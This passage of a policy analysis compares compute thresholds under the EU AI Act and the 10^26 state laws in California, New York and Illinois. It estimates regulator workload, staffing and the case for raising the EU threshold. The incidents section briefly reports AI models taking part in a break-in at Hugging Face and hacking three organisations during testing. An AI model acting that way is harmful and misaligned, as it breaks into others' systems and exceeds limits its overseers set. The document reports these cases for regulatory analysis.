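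Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters of the Code of Practice urged the Commission to set up a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can then ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. It could therefore make up to two requests a year for each model designated this way.

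Once Birch counts as a systemic-risk model, the Commission has to include it in a public list, although Article 52 sets no deadline for publishing the list.

If Corvane has signed the Code of Practice, it also needs a safety framework, a document setting out how the company manages risk across its models. The framework covers when Corvane runs extra tests, how much risk it accepts, who is responsible, and when it expects to have a model that reaches a higher risk tier. Corvane must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. For Birch, those dates are 13 April and 18 August, so the framework is due by 13 April. If Corvane already has a framework for Alder, its earlier model, it can update that and list the changes.

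Before releasing Birch, Corvane has to carry out a full risk assessment. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Corvane then describes the results to the AI Office in a model report. It can reuse any part of its assessment of Alder that still applies, so reports on similar models should take less work to write and probably less to read.

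After release, Corvane monitors how people use Birch, runs lighter tests at points set out in its framework and repeats the full assessment if circumstances change enough. It must also report serious incidents, for which the Commission has published a template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

Some of these tasks grow with the number of models and others with the number of companies.

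| Task for the AI Office | When it arises | Grows mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Read a notification | When a provider knows a model will meet the threshold | Models |
| Decide on a claim of no systemic risk | With some notifications | Models, especially those behind the frontier |
| Update the public list | After each classification | Models |
| Review a safety framework | Once per company, then after updates | Companies |
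| Review a model report | Around each release, then after updates | Models |
| Follow up a serious incident | At any time | Models, and how widely people use them |
| Discuss compliance with a provider | Throughout | Companies |

The division is not exact, because a company with ten models will need more discussion than a company with one, and a single incident can involve several models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Still, if 15 companies each revise their framework once a year, the AI Office receives slightly more than one revision a month, however many models the companies release.

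### From forecasts to notifications a month

If every new model in Kumar and Manning's median forecast were covered and companies notified the AI Office of each one separately, the office would receive about three notifications a month in 2026 and four a month in 2028.

The real number is likely to be lower, because developers don't offer every model in the EU. About three-quarters of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were evidently available there. The share could fall to half if developers kept more models out of the EU, or if more of their releases counted as versions of existing models.

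| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models above 10^25 FLOP (median forecast) | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Notifications a month if all are covered | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Notifications a month if three-quarters are covered | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Notifications a month if half are covered | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Documents a month, including reports and updates, if three-quarters are covered | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |

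The last row assumes that each covered model eventually produces five documents: a notification, a model report and three updates to that report, one every six months until a newer model replaces it. It spreads the documents for each year's new models over 12 months, although many of the updates would arrive later. The number of updates is only illustrative, but it shows why notifications are a poor measure of the total workload. Fifteen documents a month is five times the number of notifications, and incident reports would add to that.

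Successful challenges would not reduce the number of notifications, since a provider must notify the Commission to make a challenge. They would reduce the AI Office's later work on model reports, but the Commission would have to decide each challenge. Challenges should become more common as the largest training runs move further above 10^25 FLOP, because more of the models just above the threshold will be well behind the frontier. If a quarter of the 36 notifications in the three-quarters scenario for 2028 came with a challenge, the Commission would have nine to decide that year.

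Providers also notify the Commission before they release a model. If they do so six months ahead on average, the notifications in 2026 would concern half of that year's models and half of the next year's. That would mean 36 notifications instead of 32, or three a month, if all the models were covered.

Notifications will likely rise temporarily in 2027, because models that were on the EU market before the duties began have until 2 August that year to comply, which presumably includes notifying the AI Office. Many of them will be off the market by then. If ten remained and their providers waited until the deadline, the AI Office would receive about four months' worth of notifications at once.

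The forecast could also be too low. At the upper bound of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval, the total grows by nearly nine models a month in 2028. The AI Office could probably still handle the notifications at that rate, because they need to show little more than that a model meets the condition. It would have far more trouble reading roughly 100 new model reports a year closely enough to find mistakes.

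### What the Commission has disclosed

By early December 2026, the AI Office should have received about 20 to 30 notifications of new models. The higher estimate applies the median forecast to the 16 months from August 2025 to November 2026 and assumes three-quarters of the models were covered. The lower estimate assumes developers kept releasing models at the slower pace of early 2025, when they announced 11 in six months. Both estimates leave out notifications made well before release and assume providers complied.

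The European Commission has confirmed only that providers are sending it information. Its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, written before August 2026, says that providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that the AI Office has received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025. The page does not say how many models or companies were involved.

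The Commission writes on the same page that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code of Practice. Five signatories were known to have a model above the threshold in mid-2025, and a sixth, Amazon, may have one too. If these six are the only relevant signatories, and "most" means more than half, the Commission counted at most 11 relevant providers, which is within the range of 5 to 15 that the Code's drafters had assumed. This inference is weak, because other signatories may have passed the threshold since 2025 and the Commission may not have based its wording on a count. The wording does suggest that the Commission was not treating all the leading Chinese developers as relevant providers, since none of them had signed.

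The EU regulator still does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models. The exception for trade secrets is a good reason to omit unannounced models, but a less convincing one for withholding the names of models that anyone in Europe can buy.

The Commission does not appear to have published figures on challenges either, so outsiders can't tell whether providers have accepted the presumption without argument or whether the Commission has already exempted some models. This matters for the workload because a few early decisions could show other providers which arguments are worth making.

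More is known about incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report linked in its *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents by late November.

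These cases show that the number of models is a poor measure of the work involved. Two companies and a handful of models raised questions that the AI Office might spend months on, including whether the Act applied at all. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times described the Hugging Face case as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The AI Office could easily have less work in a year with twice as many notifications but no serious incidents.

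### The first formal requests, August 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask providers for information but could not compel them to answer. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

News reports differ on what the figure of "more than 30" companies refers to. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says that more than 30 general-purpose model providers received requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) refers to dozens of companies. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, reports that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with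 EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

The figure can include companies without systemic-risk models, because the copyright duties apply to all providers of general-purpose models. It does not cover every such provider, because the AI Office seems to have left out those that had already published a summary and answered its questions.

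Neither Virkkunen nor Mätzler says how many companies received the additional safety questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the request to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. If she meant the safety questions, fewer companies received them than provide systemic-risk models.

Virkkunen said the Commission mainly asked how companies use cybersecurity and physical protection of their facilities to prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after its public release.

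Each request also creates work for AI Office staff, who have to read the answers, compare them with the company's framework and model reports, and decide whether to go further. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model.

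An evaluation of this kind would take much longer than a notification, so the AI Office has to choose its cases. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission calls compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This makes the number of companies more important, because one team can discuss several models with the same provider. Dialogue also depends on providers cooperating, and companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, presumably take longer to check.

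### The call for 100 safety staff

In a July 2025 statement, the Code's drafters recommended that the AI Safety unit grow to 100 people and the whole team responsible for implementing the AI Act grow to 200. They took both figures from a recent proposal by a group of AI experts.

The safety unit was still less than half that size in 2026. Before August, Virkkunen wrote in a reply to a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, "including over 40 in its AI safety unit", as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan gave a figure of 36 in late July, and the New York Times reported about 40 in late September, according to Uuk.

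The AI Office's total of 140 staff includes units for robotics research, health, innovation policy and other subjects, and many people in those units do not work on implementing the Act. The gap between the office's staffing and the recommended 200 is therefore larger than the totals suggest. In early 2025, only about 30 of its roughly 85 employees worked on implementation, according to the European Business Review. That number has certainly grown, but the Commission does not appear to have published a current one.

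The office as a whole has grown quickly. It had more than 100 people a year after its launch in June 2024, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. It had more than 125 when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported plans to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to about 160. By 2026 it had reached the 140 that the Commission had originally planned (Eunews, 2024). Virkkunen's later figure of more than 140 suggests that hiring fell short of the 160, or that some people left.

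The safety unit may have grown again in the summer of 2026. On 31 July, ABC News ran an Associated Press story reporting that the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people, who would monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit immediately, it would have had nearly 80 people when the New York Times counted about 40. They may have been joining other units, or the Commission may not have filled the posts yet. The story may also have described the existing unit as new, since that unit had close to 38 people.

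As a rough estimate, if three-quarters of the forecast models were covered, 24 new ones would have reached the AI Office in 2026, and a safety unit of 40 would have had fewer than two people per new model. In 2028, when 36 new models would arrive, the same unit would have about one person for each. It would need 60 people to keep the 2026 ratio, and with 100 it would have nearly three per new model. These ratios overstate the staff available, because they leave no time for models released in earlier years.

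The same staff look more adequate when measured against the number of companies. For 15 providers, a staff of 40 amounts to between two and three people each, and a staff of 100 would amount to between six and seven. The drafters assumed there would be no more than 15 providers with systemic-risk duties when they made their recommendation. They evidently thought even this small group would need a much larger unit, so the case for more staff does not depend on the forecasts of hundreds of models.

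The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The United Kingdom's AI safety institute, which has no AI law to enforce, already had more than 150 people in early 2025. But it does a lot of its own research and testing, so its size is not a direct guide to how many people the AI Office needs.

Hiring the right people may be harder than getting approval for the posts. The drafters recommended copying the British institute, which recruited from leading AI companies by approaching candidates directly, paying technical staff well above normal government salaries and making offers quickly. Transformer reported that the AI Office had attracted some strong researchers but was struggling to fill senior positions, including the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed an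 adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

The drafters also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments, because staff were always working towards urgent deadlines. Someone there now seems to do at least part of this work. According to Uuk, the AI Office presented an overview of technical developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research, to the AI Act's advisory forum in November 2026.

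Outside contractors can take on some of the testing. The AI Office planned a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That is about €380,000 for each of the 24 models that might be newly covered in 2026 alone. The money would pay for more testing if the AI Office used it to develop tests that work on many models.

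The AI Office's responsibilities are also growing for reasons unrelated to the compute threshold. As Christoph described it in May 2026, the Digital Omnibus would make the office the only supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Some of the staff needed to assess new models could therefore be assigned to supervise these systems instead.

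## Laws with a 10^26 threshold since 2025

Both federal rules with a threshold of 10^26 operations ended in 2025, before either produced a count of models or companies. Three states then passed laws with the same threshold. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which should keep the number of companies low even if the number of models grows quickly. None of the three states appears to have published the number of developers its law covers.

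### The end of the federal thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security never finalized its proposed reporting rule. Public comments had closed three months before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the proposal depended on that order for its purpose and threshold. Without a final rule, no company sent the Bureau a quarterly notice, so nobody could check its estimate of zero to 15 companies against actual filings.

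The notices would have tested the estimate quickly. Under the proposal in the Federal Register, a company's notice due on 15 April 2025 would have listed every training run above 10^26 that it planned for the period up to 15 October. xAI would presumably have had to include Grok 4, which it released that July. The rule would have required every company above the thresholds to report, whereas the Bureau's January 2024 survey went only to companies it had already identified.

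The second federal rule was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export control that the Bureau published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. There were exceptions for firms based in the United States and some allied countries.

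The framework exempted models with published weights and any closed model trained with less compute than the largest published one. If a company had released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the effective threshold for closed models would have risen to that level. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it.

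The federal government has since moved away from compute thresholds. President Trump's June 2026 order uses classified benchmarks to identify covered frontier models.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature first tried to regulate these models in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it focused only on the largest and most expensive models. The successor bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold, and its company test went through three versions in the summer of 2025.

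In early July, California's SB 53 would have imposed its full set of duties on any developer with a model above 10^26. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the legislature had raised the figure to $500 million and set lighter duties for developers below it, according to a later analysis by the same committee. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

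*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the definition does not mention synthetic data. If a developer spent 7 × 10^25 operations on training and another 4 × 10^25 on generating private training data, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's guidelines but probably 7 × 10^25 under California's law, which is below the state's threshold.

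California also differs from the EU in how it treats companies that modify existing models. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it with little compute doesn't seem to become one. Under the EU's one-third rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model heavily could become a provider at a much lower level of compute. In California, a developer can qualify as soon as it starts the training run, before the model is finished.

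Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against employees who report them.

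A large frontier developer, meaning one above the revenue test, must also:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year;
- summarise its risk assessments, and the role of outside evaluators, in each transparency report;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

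The revenue test also limits the Act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act. Employees can still sue any frontier developer that retaliates against them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in summer 2025, the version then under debate covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on training one model and more than $100 million on training all their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

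The final Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The law firm Davis Polk explains that, as in California, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

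New York's law differs from California's more in its administration than in its definitions. New York is setting up an office with rulemaking power within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the Act. The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large frontier developers, defined by the same $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

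The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 mainly adds an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Each audit examines a company, so ten large developers would need ten audits a year however many frontier models they had.

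### How many developers the states expected

California's legislative analyses describe the bill's targets but don't count them. The bill author's statement in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) refers to companies spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on the most advanced models. The Assembly committee's analyses refer to the most powerful and expensive models but don't name the companies above the threshold.

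*SB 53 FAQs*, from a supporter of the bill, gave the clearest estimate. In summer 2025, when the revenue test was still $100 million, it counted two developers known to meet both tests, OpenAI and xAI. In October, the Carnegie Endowment also said the same two companies had recent models above the threshold, and expected other major developers to cross it soon.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also had two companies with compute estimates above 10^26, but they were xAI and Anthropic. Analysts could agree that the law covered about two companies and still disagree about whether OpenAI was one of them. When the count is this small, an error in one company's estimate can change it by half.

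Outsiders could estimate how many large frontier developers SB 53 covers by counting published frameworks, since each of these developers must put one on its website. Anthropic published its framework for complying with the law shortly before it took effect. The count would be approximate, because a company can also publish a framework voluntarily or in preparation for a larger model.

California's staffing estimates suggest that officials expected a manageable number of developers. According to the Senate analysis, the state's Department of Justice wanted eight staff and $2 million a year to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. That estimate seems to reflect an earlier version of the bill, because the final one sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The amount requested also depends on how much work each case involves, not only on the number of developers.

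No filing figures are available to replace these estimates. SB 53 does not require developers to register or to tell the state that they have trained a frontier model. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments through its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the page gives no totals. These filings are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents, which need not state how many developers the law covers.

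New York's register is more likely to produce an official count. A published list of large frontier developers, or even just a total, would be the first official count at the 10^26 threshold. New York does not appear to have published either as of early December 2026.

### Why a revenue test limits the number of companies

Suppose eight large developers each release three new models above 10^26 every year. In California, they would publish 24 transparency reports a year and send the state 32 quarterly summaries. If each company doubled its releases, they would publish 48 transparency reports a year but still send 32 summaries.

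The revenue test matters more as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a run of 10^26 operations fell by a quarter each year from about $225 million, it would be about $95 million after three years, and many more start-ups could raise enough money for one. Without $500 million in revenue, they would remain in the lighter category.

The revenue test mainly excludes start-ups, because thousands of companies worldwide already have more than $500 million in revenue. A bank or telecoms operator of that size would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a model above 10^26. Saudi Aramco, which had a model on Epoch AI's list, is outside the technology industry and would easily meet the revenue test. Only the compute threshold excludes companies this large, and it will do so less effectively as the cost of training at that scale falls.

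*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post on a late version of the bill, points out that the revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not only revenue from AI. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning organisations that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. xAI's total therefore includes revenue from the social network X, which it bought in March 2025. A large company also can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

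### Three developers above the threshold

Suppose three hypothetical organisations each train and release one general-purpose model in 2027. Corvane, the developer from the earlier examples, now has substantial revenue. Pellar is a start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors. Eastmere is a private university with a large hospital.

| | Corvane | Pellar | Eastmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
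| Revenue in 2026 | $3 billion | $60 million | $4 billion |
| Status in California in 2027 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Probably a large frontier developer |
| Transparency report | Full | Basic | Full |
| Published safety framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties under the Act | Yes | No | Yes |

Pellar may have more money to spend on AI than Eastmere, but investment does not count as revenue. Pellar would have been a large developer under New York's earlier spending test, since a training run of that size would probably cost well over $100 million. Under California's law, it moves into the heavier category only if its revenue passes $500 million or a company with enough revenue takes control of it. A large minority investment from such a company would count only if it brought control.

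SB 53 has no exemption for universities, and Eastmere's tuition fees, grants and hospital income could all count towards its gross revenue. Eastmere could dispute this, because the Act does not define gross revenue for a nonprofit. Its status as a frontier developer would be harder to dispute, because that depends only on training compute. The case is unlikely to arise soon because the computing involved is so expensive.

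If its revenue reached $700 million in 2027, Pellar would become a large frontier developer at the start of 2028, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. It would then need a framework even if it trained nothing new. The number of covered companies can therefore grow without any new model crossing the compute threshold.

### How the state laws compare with the EU's

The European and Californian laws create work in different ways.

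| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Routine filings | A notification for each model | Summaries from each large developer |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Not covered |
| Challenge based on a model's capabilities | Possible | No procedure |
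| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The legislature |

The EU counts models and then identifies the provider of each one, whereas California uses a model to identify its developer and then applies most of the heavier duties to the whole company. California's threshold is also more rigid, because a developer has no procedure for arguing that its model is behind the frontier and the state cannot extend the rules to a dangerous model trained with less compute. The legislature acknowledged in the Act that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require another law.

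California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and must favour definitions that are simple and outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple for a developer to apply but hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies that publish accounts.

Other changes under discussion in California would do more to add duties than to increase the number of companies covered. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 that asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety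 framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Congress could change the coverage more abruptly by passing a law that overrides the states' separate rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS on developments up to June 2026, describes such a law as a stated goal of the US government. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The American threshold will probably cover companies later than the European one. The first model with a public estimate above 10^26, Grok-3, came out 23 months after GPT-4, the first above 10^25. If each developer took 23 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26, the 12 companies above the EU threshold in mid-2025 would all be above the American one by about mid-2027.

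The few public estimates above 10^26 suggest a slower pace, though some developers may have crossed the threshold without disclosing it. Of the 12 developers, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu probably had less than $500 million in annual revenue in 2025, so the revenue test would leave nine that could have the heavier duties once their models crossed the threshold.

New entrants would face the same compute and revenue tests. Alibaba and Tencent would easily pass the revenue test, so their status would depend on training compute. A Chinese or European start-up could face the EU's full systemic-risk duties as soon as it sold a model above 10^25 FLOP there. It would need about ten times as much training compute and $500 million in revenue to face California's heavier duties.

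## Whether to raise the EU threshold

The European Commission can raise the 10^25 threshold without a new law. France and Germany want it to do so, as do the people who drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter and outside experts who studied the question for the Commission's research service. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have raised the threshold or formally proposed a new figure.

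A higher threshold would remove many models that are well behind the frontier. But the 10^26 threshold those outside experts recommended would probably also have excluded GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025.

### The Commission's two powers

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that changes a non-essential part of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, but neither has to vote in favour.

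The article sets no deadline and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware, however, makes large training runs cheaper, so more models exceed a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

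The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act. One criterion is the model's effect on the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the threshold does not have to be perfect, because if the Commission set it too high, it could still designate the models it had missed.

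However, designation makes more work for the regulator. A provider whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission and prove that the model is not among the most advanced. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to find it, gather the evidence and justify its decision. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would shift this work to the Commission for every model between 10^25 and 10^26.

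### Requests for a higher threshold

The French government asked for a new threshold before the duties had begun. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a document of 20 January that called for the change by 2 August 2025.

That date passed without one, but the Commission seemed to be preparing a change. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that it intended to brief national governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The meeting was then moved to 24 October, according to *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have published what it told the governments.

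In October 2025 the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced six studies that outside experts had prepared in close collaboration with the AI Office. Erben and colleagues, who wrote the one on compute, recommended a threshold of 10^26. Their recommendation is the closest thing to an official proposal, but the studies do not represent the Commission's position.

The Commission left the threshold out of the Digital Omnibus, the package of changes to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Bertuzzi had reported in July that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to broader reforms of EU digital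 rules, so the omission does not show that it had decided to keep 10^25.

The AI part of the Omnibus, which Parliament and the Council adopted in May 2026, left the threshold unchanged. It dealt with other problems, such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated.

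An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 but gave low priority to further criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

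### Why a fixed threshold drifts from the frontier

The main argument for raising the threshold is that the Act aims at the most advanced models, and by February 2025 a model just above the threshold was far behind them in training compute. GPT-4, the largest model in March 2023, was trained with about twice the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while Grok-3, in February 2025, was trained with about 46 times the threshold.

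Erben and colleagues write that the current threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the AI Office can evaluate each one properly. If it had to divide its time among 100 models, it might learn little about the few that could do something new.

Erben and colleagues have weak evidence for how many models the threshold will cover. They warn that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, but the projections behind this warning range from 25 to 2,007 models, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. At the pace of early 2025, the count would have reached only about 55 by mid-2026. Kumar and Manning forecast slower growth, but their count still passes 100 models in 2027, so the problem may be real but arrive later than Erben and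 colleagues feared.

A higher threshold would also reduce costs for companies. Mistral is the only EU-based developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and its two models are estimated at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would have freed both from the systemic-risk duties. This may help explain France's position, but on the public evidence only one European developer would have benefited directly.

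### Why a higher threshold could miss important models

The usual reason for caution about raising the threshold is that algorithms are improving. Estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, performance that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take between 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later. Models as capable as those that first worried legislators may therefore already be below the threshold, and raising it would exclude even more capable models.

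Supporters of a higher threshold can reply that this argument would require the Commission to lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same level of capability, possibly to less than 10^23 FLOP by now. Hundreds of models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by spring 2025. Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many old models. They would use other regulatory tools to deal with capabilities that come to require less compute.

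They also argue that training compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved, although they consider the measurements very uncertain. This argument was stronger when they wrote the study, in or before June 2025. The largest publicly known training run has hardly grown since Grok-3, so the threshold has not fallen much further below it.

GPT-5 is a more specific problem for the 10^26 proposal. If OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI believes, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded one of the most advanced models unless the Commission had designated it. Erben and colleagues had warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving existing models with additional training that used little compute, though they saw no sign of this at the time. GPT-5 doesn't prove that this has happened, but if Epoch AI is right, it shows that a leading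 model can use less compute than its predecessor.

The two sides also differ on what makes a model dangerous. One view is that the EU should judge a model by its absolute capabilities and should not exempt it for being behind the frontier. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it does not become safer when a rival releases a stronger one. Kumar and Manning similarly say that the best type of compute threshold depends on whether risk comes from the total compute used or the amount relative to the frontier.

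One reply is that a given capability can become less dangerous over time, because companies and governments may fix the weaknesses that a model could exploit, or use newer models to defend against it. The other reply, a legal one, is that the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which the Code's drafters read as limiting the duties to risks that arise at the frontier.

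The first reply is plausible for some risks, such as cyberattacks that rely on flaws companies can fix. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where defences may take years to build. The legal reply is stronger, but it doesn't settle what the threshold should be, because compute is only a rough guide to which models are at the frontier.

Some harms don't depend on advanced capabilities. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a political bias in a popular chatbot, which could influence public debate even if the underlying model was mediocre. They expect such harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but think they are almost certainly happening already. A higher compute threshold could exclude some widely used models that cause them.

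Opponents of a change can also point to the number of companies, which was still within the drafters' range of 5 to 15 providers in August 2025 and probably near the top of it in late 2026. If the AI Office deals mainly with companies, its workload so far is smaller than the model counts suggest. Supporters can answer that the office has to assess models one by one. Both points are fair, but a higher threshold would reduce the office's work proportionally less than the number of models, because the models it removed would mostly be older or smaller ones, which should need less attention than those that remained.

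### What different thresholds would have covered

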